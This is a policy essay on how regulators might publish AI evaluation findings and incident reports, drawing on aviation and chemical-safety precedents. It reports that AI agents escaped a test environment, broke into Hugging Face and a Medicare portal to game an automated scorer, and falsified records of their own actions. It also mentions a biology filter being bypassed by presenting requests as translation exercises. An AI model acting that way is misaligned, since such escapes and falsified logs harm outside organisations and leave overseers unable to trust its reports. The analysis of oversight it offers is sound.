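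The sources are anonymous, but the companies' replies confirm that Anthropic wants to approve some reports and that OpenAI wants to decide what is confidential. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, it could insist on approving the first reports from the arrangement. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking that evaluators control their findings and be protected from retaliation.

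METR and Redwood Research had already experienced some of this pressure. In the summer they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The two groups changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings. But according to Reuters, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

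Comparing the full and redacted texts would not detect that kind of restraint, because a softened sentence would appear in both. A regulator could also ask the evaluator for its first draft, dated before the developer saw it, and compare that with the final version.

### Reading without copying

A regulator can also let people read a document without letting them take it away. Charnock and colleagues note that a ban on taking copies offsite can make a developer more willing to show evaluators sensitive material. The United States has offered ordinary citizens similar access to information about chemical accidents.

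Under the Clean Air Act, plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals must file worst-case scenarios, which estimate how far a toxic release could spread and how many people live within reach. When the Environmental Protection Agency considered posting the scenarios online, the FBI warned that terrorists could search them for the deadliest targets. In 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which temporarily exempted the scenarios from FOIA. The act also required the government to weigh the risk of terrorism against the incentive that publicity gives plants to become safer.

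The resulting rules, issued in 2000, created at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors show photo identification and sign in. They can read the scenarios on paper and take notes, but not make copies. Each month a visitor can see the files of up to 10 plants anywhere in the country, plus those of plants that could affect the area where they live or work. The law separately provides for qualified researchers to obtain the information, on condition that they don't pass it on.

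Supervised reading rooms suit files on chemical plants because residents mainly need to know about the few plants nearby, while a searchable national list would be far more useful to an attacker. But much of the danger in an AI file is in short passages, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. A visitor could copy the prompt into a notebook in a minute, so a reading room would hardly protect it. Supervised viewing works better for long records in which no single page is very dangerous, such as transcripts of a model's ordinary work inside a company or logs of how staff handled alarms. A researcher could look for patterns in hundreds of pages and leave with only a page of conclusions.

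The regulator itself should check the notes against a published list of what visitors may not take away. If the developer checks them, it can remove an unwelcome observation before anyone else reads it.

### Model M's critical evaluation

In the invented file on Model M, the third-party evaluator tested the filter that is supposed to block dangerous biology questions. Its report, also invented, contains this passage:

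> We sent 200 requests for prohibited biological information, and the filter missed 62 of them. In most of those 62, we presented the request as a translation exercise. The developer has known about this weakness for five months but has not retrained the filter. It builds the filter by having an older model rewrite refused requests in 40 styles. We do not think the filter supports a rating of moderate risk.

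The developer asks the regulator to remove everything after the first sentence as commercially sensitive. The regulator publishes this instead:

> We sent 200 requests for prohibited biological information, and the filter missed 62 of them. [*The regulator removed one sentence on the wording that got past the filter. The wording required no technical skill. Ground: public safety. Review: when the developer repairs the filter, or on 1 March 2027 at the latest.*] The developer has known about this weakness for five months but has not retrained the filter. [*The regulator removed one clause on how the developer builds the filter. Ground: trade secret. Review: 1 December 2027.*] We do not think the filter supports a rating of moderate risk.

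An attacker could use the trick at once, so the regulator withholds it until the developer has repaired the filter. But the public needs to know whether getting past the filter took a specialist or a patient amateur, and the regulator can safely publish the label that shows this. The figure of 62 in 200 reveals that the filter is weak, but this adds little to what AISI has already reported about the safeguards of the systems it has tested. If the repair would take only a week or two, the regulator could reasonably hold back the whole passage until the repair is done.

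A competitor might copy the method of building the filter, so the regulator removes the clause that describes it. Publishing the five-month delay would embarrass the developer but would not help anyone build a better filter, so the regulator leaves it in. The regulator keeps the full text and the evaluator's first draft, and asks the evaluator to check the published version against both. The developer can publish a reply disputing the evaluator's conclusion.

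## Publishing totals instead of individual findings

The invented file on Model M also contains incident counts from four developers. The regulator could publish only the total of the four counts. Publishing totals or trends across developers without naming them is called aggregate disclosure.

Totals can show whether a problem is growing and, if the regulator sorts incidents by cause, what keeps going wrong. Suppose that in 7 of 11 incidents, staff had given an agent wider permissions than its task required. Every developer could then check the permissions of its own agents without knowing whose had misbehaved. The regulator should also publish how much developers used their agents, because if incidents doubled while hours of use quadrupled, incidents per hour would have halved.

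A customer can't learn from a total which developer is worse or whether a particular model is safe. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead publishes safety results for 78 models by name. One of its tests gives agents opportunities to cheat on ordinary tasks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average for these four is about 30%, which differs from each model's rate by more than 20 percentage points.

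### The AI Security Institute's pooled results

Until December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had shared its test results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* then combined two years of tests on more than 30 systems. An appendix says, "We do not label specific models or companies." The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report is meant to improve transparency and public understanding. AISI also uses its findings in its work with companies, national security bodies and other governments, so this is a form of tiered disclosure.

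The report shows how quickly the best models improved. In late 2023 they completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and about two years later they completed 50%. AISI also tested skills that a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

With results from many models, AISI could also look for common causes, which a report on a single model could not have shown. It compared models' general ability with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them.

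The report is much less useful to someone choosing a model. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours between two systems, which the report identifies only as Model A and Model B. The report adds that some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks. Customers can't tell which ones to avoid, so their developers face little pressure to improve. Naming the systems would also have told attackers which ones to try, which is a good reason to keep the names secret until a developer fixes the weakness, but not afterwards.

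Some of the figures soon went out of date. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026 AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI later said that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed that trend. It promised regular editions of the report, but no second edition seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026.

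AISI names models in some narrower studies. In one, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Both models' weights are public, so AISI could test them without their developers' permission. Developers of closed models may agree to early testing more readily if they expect AISI to pool the results.

### How a rival can work out a company's count

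Pooling hides less when there are few companies. In the invented file on Model M, the four developers report 9, 1, 1 and 0 incidents, a total of 11. A developer that reported 1 can subtract its own incident from the published total and learn that its rivals had 10 between them. If it has heard which rival is having trouble, it can estimate that rival's count at up to 10, close to the true figure of 9.

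Statistical offices have the same difficulty when they publish sales figures for an industry with only a few companies. One of the tests they use is the p-percent rule, which treats a total as unsafe to publish if

total − largest count − second-largest count < p% of the largest count.

The left side is how much the second-largest contributor would overestimate the largest contributor's share if it subtracted its own share from the total and attributed the rest to that company. The office chooses p, the smallest percentage error it considers adequate protection. For the four developers, the left side is 11 − 9 − 1 = 1. With p at 15, the right side is 15% of 9, or 1.35. Since 1 is smaller than 1.35, the regulator should not publish the total.

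The same total would be safe to publish if the developers had reported 3, 3, 3 and 2, because the left side would be 5 and the right side only 0.45. But if the regulator withheld the total only when one developer dominated, withholding it would reveal that one did. So here too, the regulator needs a format it can use every time.

The rule also assumes that each developer knows only its own count. But developers with good records may want to advertise them. If one of the developers that reported 1 and the developer that reported 0 both published their counts, anyone could work out from the total that the other two had 10 incidents between them. California's annual anonymised report could have this problem too.

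Before applying the rule, a regulator should ask whether the count of 9 deserves protection. Statistical offices protect companies' figures because they promised to do so in return for the data. An incident count is not a trade secret in the ordinary sense, and customers may need to know about a bad safety record.

A better reason to withhold names is that the counts may not be comparable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will interpret a vague definition of an incident differently. The forum represents leading developers, who have an interest in narrow reporting duties, but the warning is sensible. The developer with 9 incidents may monitor its agents more closely than the others, in which case publishing its name would punish it for being careful.

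### Making the total safer to publish

A regulator that has decided to protect the counts can still publish useful information in several ways. The examples below use the same invented file, whose counts cover six months.

| Remedy | Example | Effect on secrecy | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer period | In the next six months the developers report 2, 6, 3 and 2. Their yearly counts are 11, 7, 4 and 2, a total of 24. | Safe: 24 − 11 − 7 = 6, and 15% of 11 is 1.65. | Readers wait longer and can't see changes within the year. |
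| Broader category | The regulator adds 6, 8, 5 and 4 near misses to the original counts, which become 15, 9, 6 and 4, a total of 34. | Safe: 34 − 15 − 9 = 10, and 15% of 15 is 2.25. | A serious intrusion counts the same as a harmless near miss. |
| Range | The regulator publishes "10 to 19 incidents". | A developer that reported 1 knows only that its rivals had between 9 and 18. | A rise from 11 to 18 is invisible, but a rise from 19 to 20 looks important. |
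| Delay | The regulator publishes the total of 11 after 18 months. | Rivals can still do the subtraction, but they learn about models that may no longer be in use. | The warning may come too late for anyone to act on it. |
| Consent | The regulator publishes the total of 11 if the developer with 9 incidents agrees. | That developer accepts that rivals may work out its count. | It can refuse when the figures are bad. |

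A longer period helps only if it spreads the incidents more evenly among the developers. If the developers reported 9, 1, 1 and 0 again, the yearly counts would be 18, 2, 2 and 0. The total would still fail the rule, because 22 − 18 − 2 = 2, which is less than 2.7. The regulator must also avoid publishing figures that people can subtract from one another. If it published the yearly total of 24 and the second half's total of 13, readers could work out the first half's unsafe total of 11, even though both published figures pass the rule.

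Requiring every developer's consent lets the regulator publish the exact total, but it also lets the developer with the worst record block publication. The regulator could reduce this problem by getting that consent before anyone knows the counts.

A range is probably the best choice for this file. The public would learn roughly how many incidents there were in each six-month period, and the regulator wouldn't need anyone's permission to publish it. The regulator could also describe common causes, as long as the description doesn't point to a single company.

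### How NASA collects aviation reports

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from confidential reports. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

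The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no such power, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use the system to report unsafe events that did not end in an accident. Analysts with aviation experience read the reports and sometimes call the reporter for more details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name and contact details as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. To further protect the reporter's identity, the public database gives only the month of an event and a six-hour block of the day, and often replaces the airport's name with a code.

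The FAA also does not use the reports to punish the people who file them, and it normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person filed within 10 days and meets certain other conditions.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA sends an alert to the airport, manufacturer or FAA office that could fix it, but can't order anyone to act. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter with lessons from recent reports. Because it removes identities from the reports but keeps the accounts of what happened, people in aviation get much more from the system than totals.

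Most of the evidence for the system's value is indirect. People have filed more than two million reports, which suggests that they trust it, and NASA can cite hazards that others fixed after an alert. The number of accidents it has prevented is much harder to estimate, since aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

NASA warns readers not to treat its counts as rates. Reporting is voluntary, and NASA does not verify most of what people send. Pilots have a particular reason to report mistakes that could bring a penalty. The number of reports also grew when airlines began forwarding reports from their own safety programmes. A hundred reports of the same kind of mistake show that it happens, but not how often per flight. Counts of AI incidents would be similarly hard to interpret, especially if developers began looking for incidents more carefully.

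A similar system could be valuable for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that near misses are poorly documented, even though researchers could use them to check risk models for catastrophes that have never happened. But keeping reporters anonymous would be harder than in aviation. The United States has many thousands of airline pilots, while the Frontier Model Forum has six member companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A detailed account of an unusual incident could identify the developer even if it didn't name the company.

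Those six companies agreed in March 2025 to share information with one another about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum says this has already made members' models safer and more secure, but its brief doesn't describe the improvements, so the public has little evidence to judge the claim by.

### When to name the developer

NASA's promise of confidentiality doesn't cover reports of accidents and crimes, which it passes to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached. The National Transportation Safety Board names the airline in its public accident reports. An AI regulator could likewise keep near misses anonymous but name the developer once an incident reached a stated level of severity.

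AISI already names models in some of its most serious findings. On 1 December 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off and that no human defenders were present. The National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless advised British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Because AISI named the models, those organisations could see that two recent OpenAI models had succeeded where the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI also names models in less alarming studies, so it doesn't appear to base the decision to name a model on how serious the finding is.

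A regulator should write such a rule before it needs one, and base it on what happened in the incident. The rule could require naming the developer whenever an AI system harms or breaks into an outside organisation. If Model M's developer is the one with 9 incidents, and one of them is the agent's intrusion into another organisation's computer, the regulator would name the developer for that incident and pool the rest. The remaining counts of 8, 1, 1 and 0 still fail the p-percent rule, because 10 − 8 − 1 = 1 is less than 1.2, so the regulator should publish their total as a range.

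Developers would have a reason to slightly understate how serious an incident was, or to investigate it less thoroughly. The regulator should therefore classify incidents itself and have the power to request the underlying records. The Frontier Model Forum argues that overly broad reporting duties discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. That is a good reason to set the threshold fairly high and keep the promise of anonymity for incidents below it.

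A severity rule makes less sense for tests the regulator runs itself. Their results depend much less on a developer's candour, and they are comparable if the regulator gives every model the same test under the same conditions. After any delay needed for repairs, a regulator with a legal right to test models could publish all the results by name, good and bad, as the Federal Reserve does with its stress tests.

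## What to publish after an AI incident

When an AI agent gets into an organisation's computers, the organisation needs to know what the agent read, changed or copied, and how to keep other agents out. An anonymised count of incidents is little help with this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused real-world harm, though there was no generally agreed definition as of July 2025.

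A risk finding concerns harm that may never happen, so an official has to guess how likely it is. After a break-in, the official knows that it happened and usually who was harmed. Those people are entitled to the facts whether or not publishing them makes any model safer, much as a patient is entitled to know about a surgeon's mistake. They may also need the facts quickly to limit the damage.

The details of a break-in can help an attacker more than a test result would, because the method has already worked on a real target. But as with any software flaw, the danger usually shrinks once users install a fix, so details that are too dangerous to publish in the first week may be harmless six months later.

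### Four stages of disclosure

The developer should send a first notice as soon as it has good reason to think its system has affected someone else. The victim should get every detail that could help, including technical ones the developer is still unsure about. The regulator needs to know at least the date, the model and the likely victim. Telling the public can usually wait a few days, unless people have to protect themselves, for example by changing a password.

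Containment lasts until the victim has fixed the weakness that let the attacker in and other users of the same software have had a chance to do so. During this period, the regulator can announce that an incident happened, which developer was responsible and whether the danger is over. It should withhold details of the weakness and the method of attack.

During the investigation, the regulator can publish dates, the models involved and the number of people or systems affected as investigators confirm them. It should wait to publish explanations, because early ones are often wrong and the developer will favour those that flatter it.

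The final account should give the causes, the warnings people missed, the regulator's own actions and the changes the developer must make. Most of the technical detail should be safe to publish by then, and the regulator can set a review date for the rest.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Agents running on the two models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July, before either company knew whose agents were responsible.

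OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents. On 20 July they compared evidence with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face, the victim, had published five days earlier and had not needed anyone's permission.

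OpenAI (2026) called the findings in its first account preliminary and soon had to revise them. It had described the research model as "pre-release", but on 28 July it said the model was an internal prototype it never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI dated these updates and put them on the same page, so readers could see what had changed.

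The first account was least reliable about the agents' motives. OpenAI said all the evidence suggested that the agents wanted the solutions to their test. METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives both explanations. An early notice would be safer if it described what the agents did and left out why they did it.

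OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The contents of that notice do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI told European officials more than it told the public, or told them sooner.

### Why California did not require a report

California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Lawmakers had narrowed some of the bill's categories to events that actually cause harm, according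 to a California State Assembly analysis.

Nobody had been hurt, so the only category of reportable incident that might apply was a model deceiving its own developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions for that category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI. The law requires the deception to fall outside the test's design, and any deception here arguably did, because the test was meant to measure hacking. But in July there was no public evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The hardest condition to meet was that the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena concluded that reporting was arguably not required.

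Sixteen days after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research published evidence on the question of deception. The agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained small falsifications. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. Lawyers could still argue either way, but a developer has only 15 days to report under SB 53, and this evidence took more than a month to assemble. Arnold and Llerena object that, under this law, a developer may have to finish an investigation to find out whether it must report.

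On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. The lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand over records that SB 53 did not require it to report, but it also gives other developers' lawyers a reason to keep first accounts of incidents short.

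### What the August reports revealed and left out

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. The reports answered several of the questions that Arnold and Llerena had listed as unanswered in OpenAI's first account.

| Question | OpenAI's account of 21 July | After the August reports |
|---|---|---|
| Were there earlier warnings? | No mention | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May |
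| When did OpenAI detect the agents' activity? | No date | An alert on 27 June, a security incident on 5 July, and the decisive alert on 19 July |
| How many agents took part? | No figure | About 1,200 exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Who else was affected? | No one named besides Hugging Face | Several services, including one that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1" |
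| What had OpenAI told the agents to do? | A general description | The exact instructions remain unpublished |
| Did OpenAI's safeguards and staff perform well? | A promise to strengthen safeguards | OpenAI's own assessment only |

Some of these answers were embarrassing. OpenAI disclosed that after the June alert, its on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's internal systems, yet hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI said the leaders handling the July incident had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. It also said that a monitoring system it now uses would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the outside investigators did not check this claim.

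The report also showed how a true early statement can leave out something important. In July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that another internal model was also involved in a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, though OpenAI had trained the two differently and did not plan to release the one involved in the intrusion.

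In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that the report omits the instructions given to the agents and that OpenAI did not respond to a question about them. Those instructions would probably give an attacker little help, and they could show how hard OpenAI had pushed the agents to succeed. Forlini also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's own account, which included lines of code. The case for leaving out code is stronger, especially if other companies may have similar weaknesses.

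METR and Redwood Research could not fill the gaps about OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI limited their inquiry to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. Under the agreement, they did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or the company's investigation and repairs. OpenAI also capped verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning at 30, although the investigators' private report had more than 100. They originally had two days at OpenAI's offices. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts. The public therefore has a fairly good independent account of the agents' actions, but must rely on OpenAI for information about the company's own conduct.

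### The Australian Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its old records for other incidents. In one, on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

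Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email gave the agency what a victim needs, a description of what the agent had done and an offer of evidence, but nobody there noticed it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the break-in. The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in on 19 September.

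Agreeing on who will publish first can also delay disclosure. On 18 September, one of the responsible minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had promised to publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. The agency's chief information security officer said he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement".

A short delay was reasonable while the agency checked its logs. But the portal was already offline, so publication would have helped hackers much less than it would have a week earlier. A promise with no end date would also have let either side keep the incident secret indefinitely. A fixed date, which both sides could bring forward, would have protected the investigation without letting either side block publication.

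Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach less than two weeks before a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. By then, more than three months had passed since the break-in. At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

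Kwon said OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is some evidence that companies can send notices quickly when they decide to, although the agent in that case had set off an alarm during the test, which makes an incident much easier to report.

OpenAI's executives testified in public. Australian parliamentary committees can also hear evidence in private, but it is unclear from coverage of the hearing whether this one did, or how much. Neither the company nor the agency had a duty to publish a final account, so the public depended on a senator to pursue the matter. The delays inside the government became public only on 23 November, when the minister released almost 100 pages of correspondence at the senator's request.

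### How American transport investigators publish

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate an air accident without being invited, and it can demand records and testimony. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, so it can criticise the FAA, which regulates airlines and aircraft makers. The NTSB needs the manufacturer's engineers and lets the company take part, but it decides what to investigate and writes the report itself. Participants may not release information from the investigation without its approval.

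After a major accident, the board normally publishes a preliminary report in about 30 days, which gives the known facts but doesn't state a cause. It later opens a public docket, an online file of interviews, photographs, test results and specialists' factual reports. The final report, which states the probable cause, often takes one to two years.

The board followed this pattern after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight on 5 January 2024. On 6 February it reported evidence that four bolts had been missing when the aircraft left the factory. In June it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information because Boeing had discussed the case with reporters. In August it published thousands of pages of evidence. In June 2025 it blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers, and also criticised the FAA's oversight. METR and Redwood Research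 had no comparable power over OpenAI, which set the limits of their inquiry and could publish its own account at any time.

In March 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, as part of a framework that also included mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. To work like the NTSB, such an agency would need a legal right to enter a developer's offices, question its staff and choose which dates to examine. It would also need evidence. Airliners must carry flight recorders, but no comparable rule specifies which records AI developers must keep. Even in aviation, the Alaska investigators learned that Boeing had overwritten security video of the work on the panel.

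A public docket would be riskier for AI than for aviation, because a complete log of an agent's attack could serve as instructions for another attack, while photographs of a missing bolt don't help anyone bring down an aircraft. The agency could publish interviews, timelines and test instructions, and let only vetted specialists read the full logs until the weakness was repaired. The law bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit audio but lets it release a transcript of the parts relevant to the accident. An AI agency could similarly choose which excerpts of an agent's reasoning to publish, without the developer limiting how much.

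A final report after two years would also come too late to influence the design of the next few models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry into the root causes of an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, but says a narrower early one could give the public basic facts sooner. One developer has already notified more than 100 organisations, so an agency would have to choose which cases to investigate. It could examine every serious intrusion and a sample of near misses.

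### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI points out that people learned of the recent incidents from developers, breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Its brief makes seven recommendations:

- require reports of near misses;
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases;
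- make it easier to trace an agent to its developer;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test legal protections for developers that report early and candidly;
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The two cases support several of these. Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it, and Services Australia hadn't noticed the attack at all, so neither could have warned the developer. Both incidents happened before any public release of the main model involved, so they could have been missed under the rule that *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommended, which made reporting mandatory only after deployment. But searching preserved records can be expensive. The week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review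 about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents with help from its models, according to Information Age.

Arnold and Llerena would base what developers must report on how much the government or the public could learn from it. An unexpected capability in biology or hacking, or a security failure, would qualify even if nobody was harmed. The first notice could be very short, with a fuller report once the developer had dealt with the emergency or when officials asked for one. Regulators would need power to investigate and to adjust the rules as they learned which events mattered. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to tell the public more where they safely can. Within days of OpenAI's first account, outside experts and even employees of rival companies had asked many of the questions that investigators later pursued.

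The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep more of this information in restricted channels. In a brief published two months before the attack on Hugging Face, the industry group distinguished between voluntarily sharing warnings, formally reporting defined incidents, and containing an incident. It would keep near-miss reporting mostly voluntary and require formal reports only above precise thresholds, so that companies stay willing to volunteer warnings. It also warned that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if officials expect a full analysis.

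A two-part report answers the objection about deadlines, because a company can state the date of an intrusion before it understands the cause. The demand for precision is also reasonable, but a threshold can be precise without being high. The threshold "an agent reached the internet when its developer had forbidden it" is much easier to apply than California's test of deception, and OpenAI would have met that threshold in May.

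The case for voluntary channels is weaker. OpenAI had signed the forum's sharing agreement, but its own leaders didn't grasp the importance of the May warnings, so rivals probably didn't hear about them in time. A legal duty might not have helped either, unless it had required the team that saw the agents' messages to tell someone outside the company.

The forum's argument about candour applies best to near misses that affected nobody outside the developer. A regulator could require developers to report these but otherwise treat the reports much as NASA treats pilots' reports, keeping the source confidential and publishing the lessons. Once an agent has entered another organisation's system, that organisation can speak publicly, as Hugging Face did, and the developer has a much weaker case for secrecy.

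### A release schedule for Model M

In the invented file on Model M, an agent entered an outside organisation's computer system. Suppose that it did so on 30 October 2026 through a flaw in widely used software and copied some customer records, and that the developer discovered this on 2 November. The regulator could set the following schedule.

| Date | What the organisation and regulator receive | What the public receives | What stays secret |
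|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2026 | The organisation gets everything the developer knows. The regulator gets a one-page notice. The software's maker gets the details of the flaw. | Nothing yet | The whole incident |
| 9 November | A daily update until the agent's access has ended | The names of the developer and the model, the date, the kind of data copied, and whether the access has ended. The organisation writes to its customers directly. | The flaw and the method of attack |
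| 2 December | The full logs and the developer's first analysis | A timeline that includes earlier warnings, the safeguards that were off, and the number of systems affected | The flaw, unless users have had time to install a repair |
| 1 February 2027 | The investigators' draft, with a chance to correct factual errors | A docket with interviews, the agent's instructions and selected excerpts from its reasoning | Logs that would help someone repeat the attack, which vetted specialists can read |
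| 3 May 2027 | The final report, two days before publication | The causes, the required changes, and a judgement on how the developer and the regulator acted | Any passage that still works as instructions, with a label in its place |
| 1 November 2027 | Notice of the passages due for release | Everything that no longer helps an attacker | Only what the regulator can still justify, with a new review date |

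The organisation can decide whether the November announcement names it, unless naming it is the only way customers would learn that the agent had copied their records. The developer doesn't get the same choice, because its system caused the harm.

Some events should change the publication dates. If other attackers begin to use the flaw, the regulator should warn the public immediately and explain how to reduce the danger, even if no fix exists. If the software's maker needs more time after February, the regulator can hold back the technical details but should publish the rest of the docket on time. The police may ask it to delay publishing a document that would alert a suspect, but they should give a reason and an end date.

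The regulator should publish the schedule itself on 9 November, so that anyone can see when it misses a deadline.

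## Checking a regulator whose findings stay secret

Anyone can see when a regulator misses a published deadline. If its files are secret, outsiders will find it much harder to discover that it has misread a test, ignored a warning or treated one developer more leniently than another. The developer involved may know, but it will rarely complain about leniency. Everyone else depends on the few people who can read the files and on what those people are allowed to say.

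### Who can read a closed file

Members of the congressional intelligence committees can question officials in closed session, subpoena documents and cut an agency's budget. They can publish their conclusions, but normally leave out whatever the executive still considers classified. Committees can fail because their members have little time and few technical staff, or because the majority belongs to the President's party. Individual legislators have less power, because a letter from them can't force the administration to reply. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August 2026 about its "black-box" process for limiting access to advanced models. They sensibly asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

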